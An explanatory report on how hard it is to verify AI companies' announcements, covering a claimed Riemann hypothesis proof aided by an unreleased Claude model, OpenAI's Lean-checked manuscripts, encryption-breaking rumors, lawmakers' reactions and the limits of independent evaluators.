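According to Yeni Şafak, Axios reported that an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with help from an unreleased Claude model. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1859. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

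The OpenAI results have been checked more, but unevenly. The Next Web reported in October that OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, Yeni Şafak reports a presentation and mentions no independent verification. The solution is still only the developer's claim, and specialists would have to examine the argument before anyone could treat the problem as solved.

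Even if every proof is correct, a list of successes leaves out much of what people need to know, including how many problems the model failed to solve, what each attempt cost, and how much a skilled mathematician contributed. Someone with access could find out by giving the model a few problems of their own. A school deciding whether to change its mathematics course would learn more from an afternoon of such testing than from 722 manuscripts its teachers can't follow.

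Most claims are also harder to check than a proof. In the days before Amodei's essay, people in the AI industry passed on rumors that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, which protects nearly everything sent over the internet. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had not confirmed the rumors, and some experts thought they were probably exaggerated or based on mistakes. A bank's security team that heard the rumor had no way to test it, so it had to choose between ignoring a possible emergency and spending money on a threat that might not exist.

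Announcements work better for officials, who mostly need to know that something is possible and can ask experts to confirm it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Brian Schatz responded to the Axios report without needing to try the models. Casar called on his fellow Democrats to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority, and Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, IBTimes UK reported. But they made these statements on the day of the report, and it is too early to say whether they will lead to a law.

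Independent evaluators could make announcements more reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz called this an excellent commitment but wrote that it had not fully held up in practice, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying to provide. Evaluators with partial access can still catch false claims about what a model does in a test, but they can't give a teacher or a translator experience with the model, and the public has to trust their judgment and independence.

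The public may also come to trust companies' warnings less. Several times since GPT-2, companies have warned about a model and later released it or something stronger. Each time, people who see no disaster have some reason to take the next warning less seriously, even if the delay prevented one. *Same Song, New Ticker* describes hearing such warnings since 2019 and concludes that the only new thing about the latest one was that Anthropic's shares were now on the stock market.
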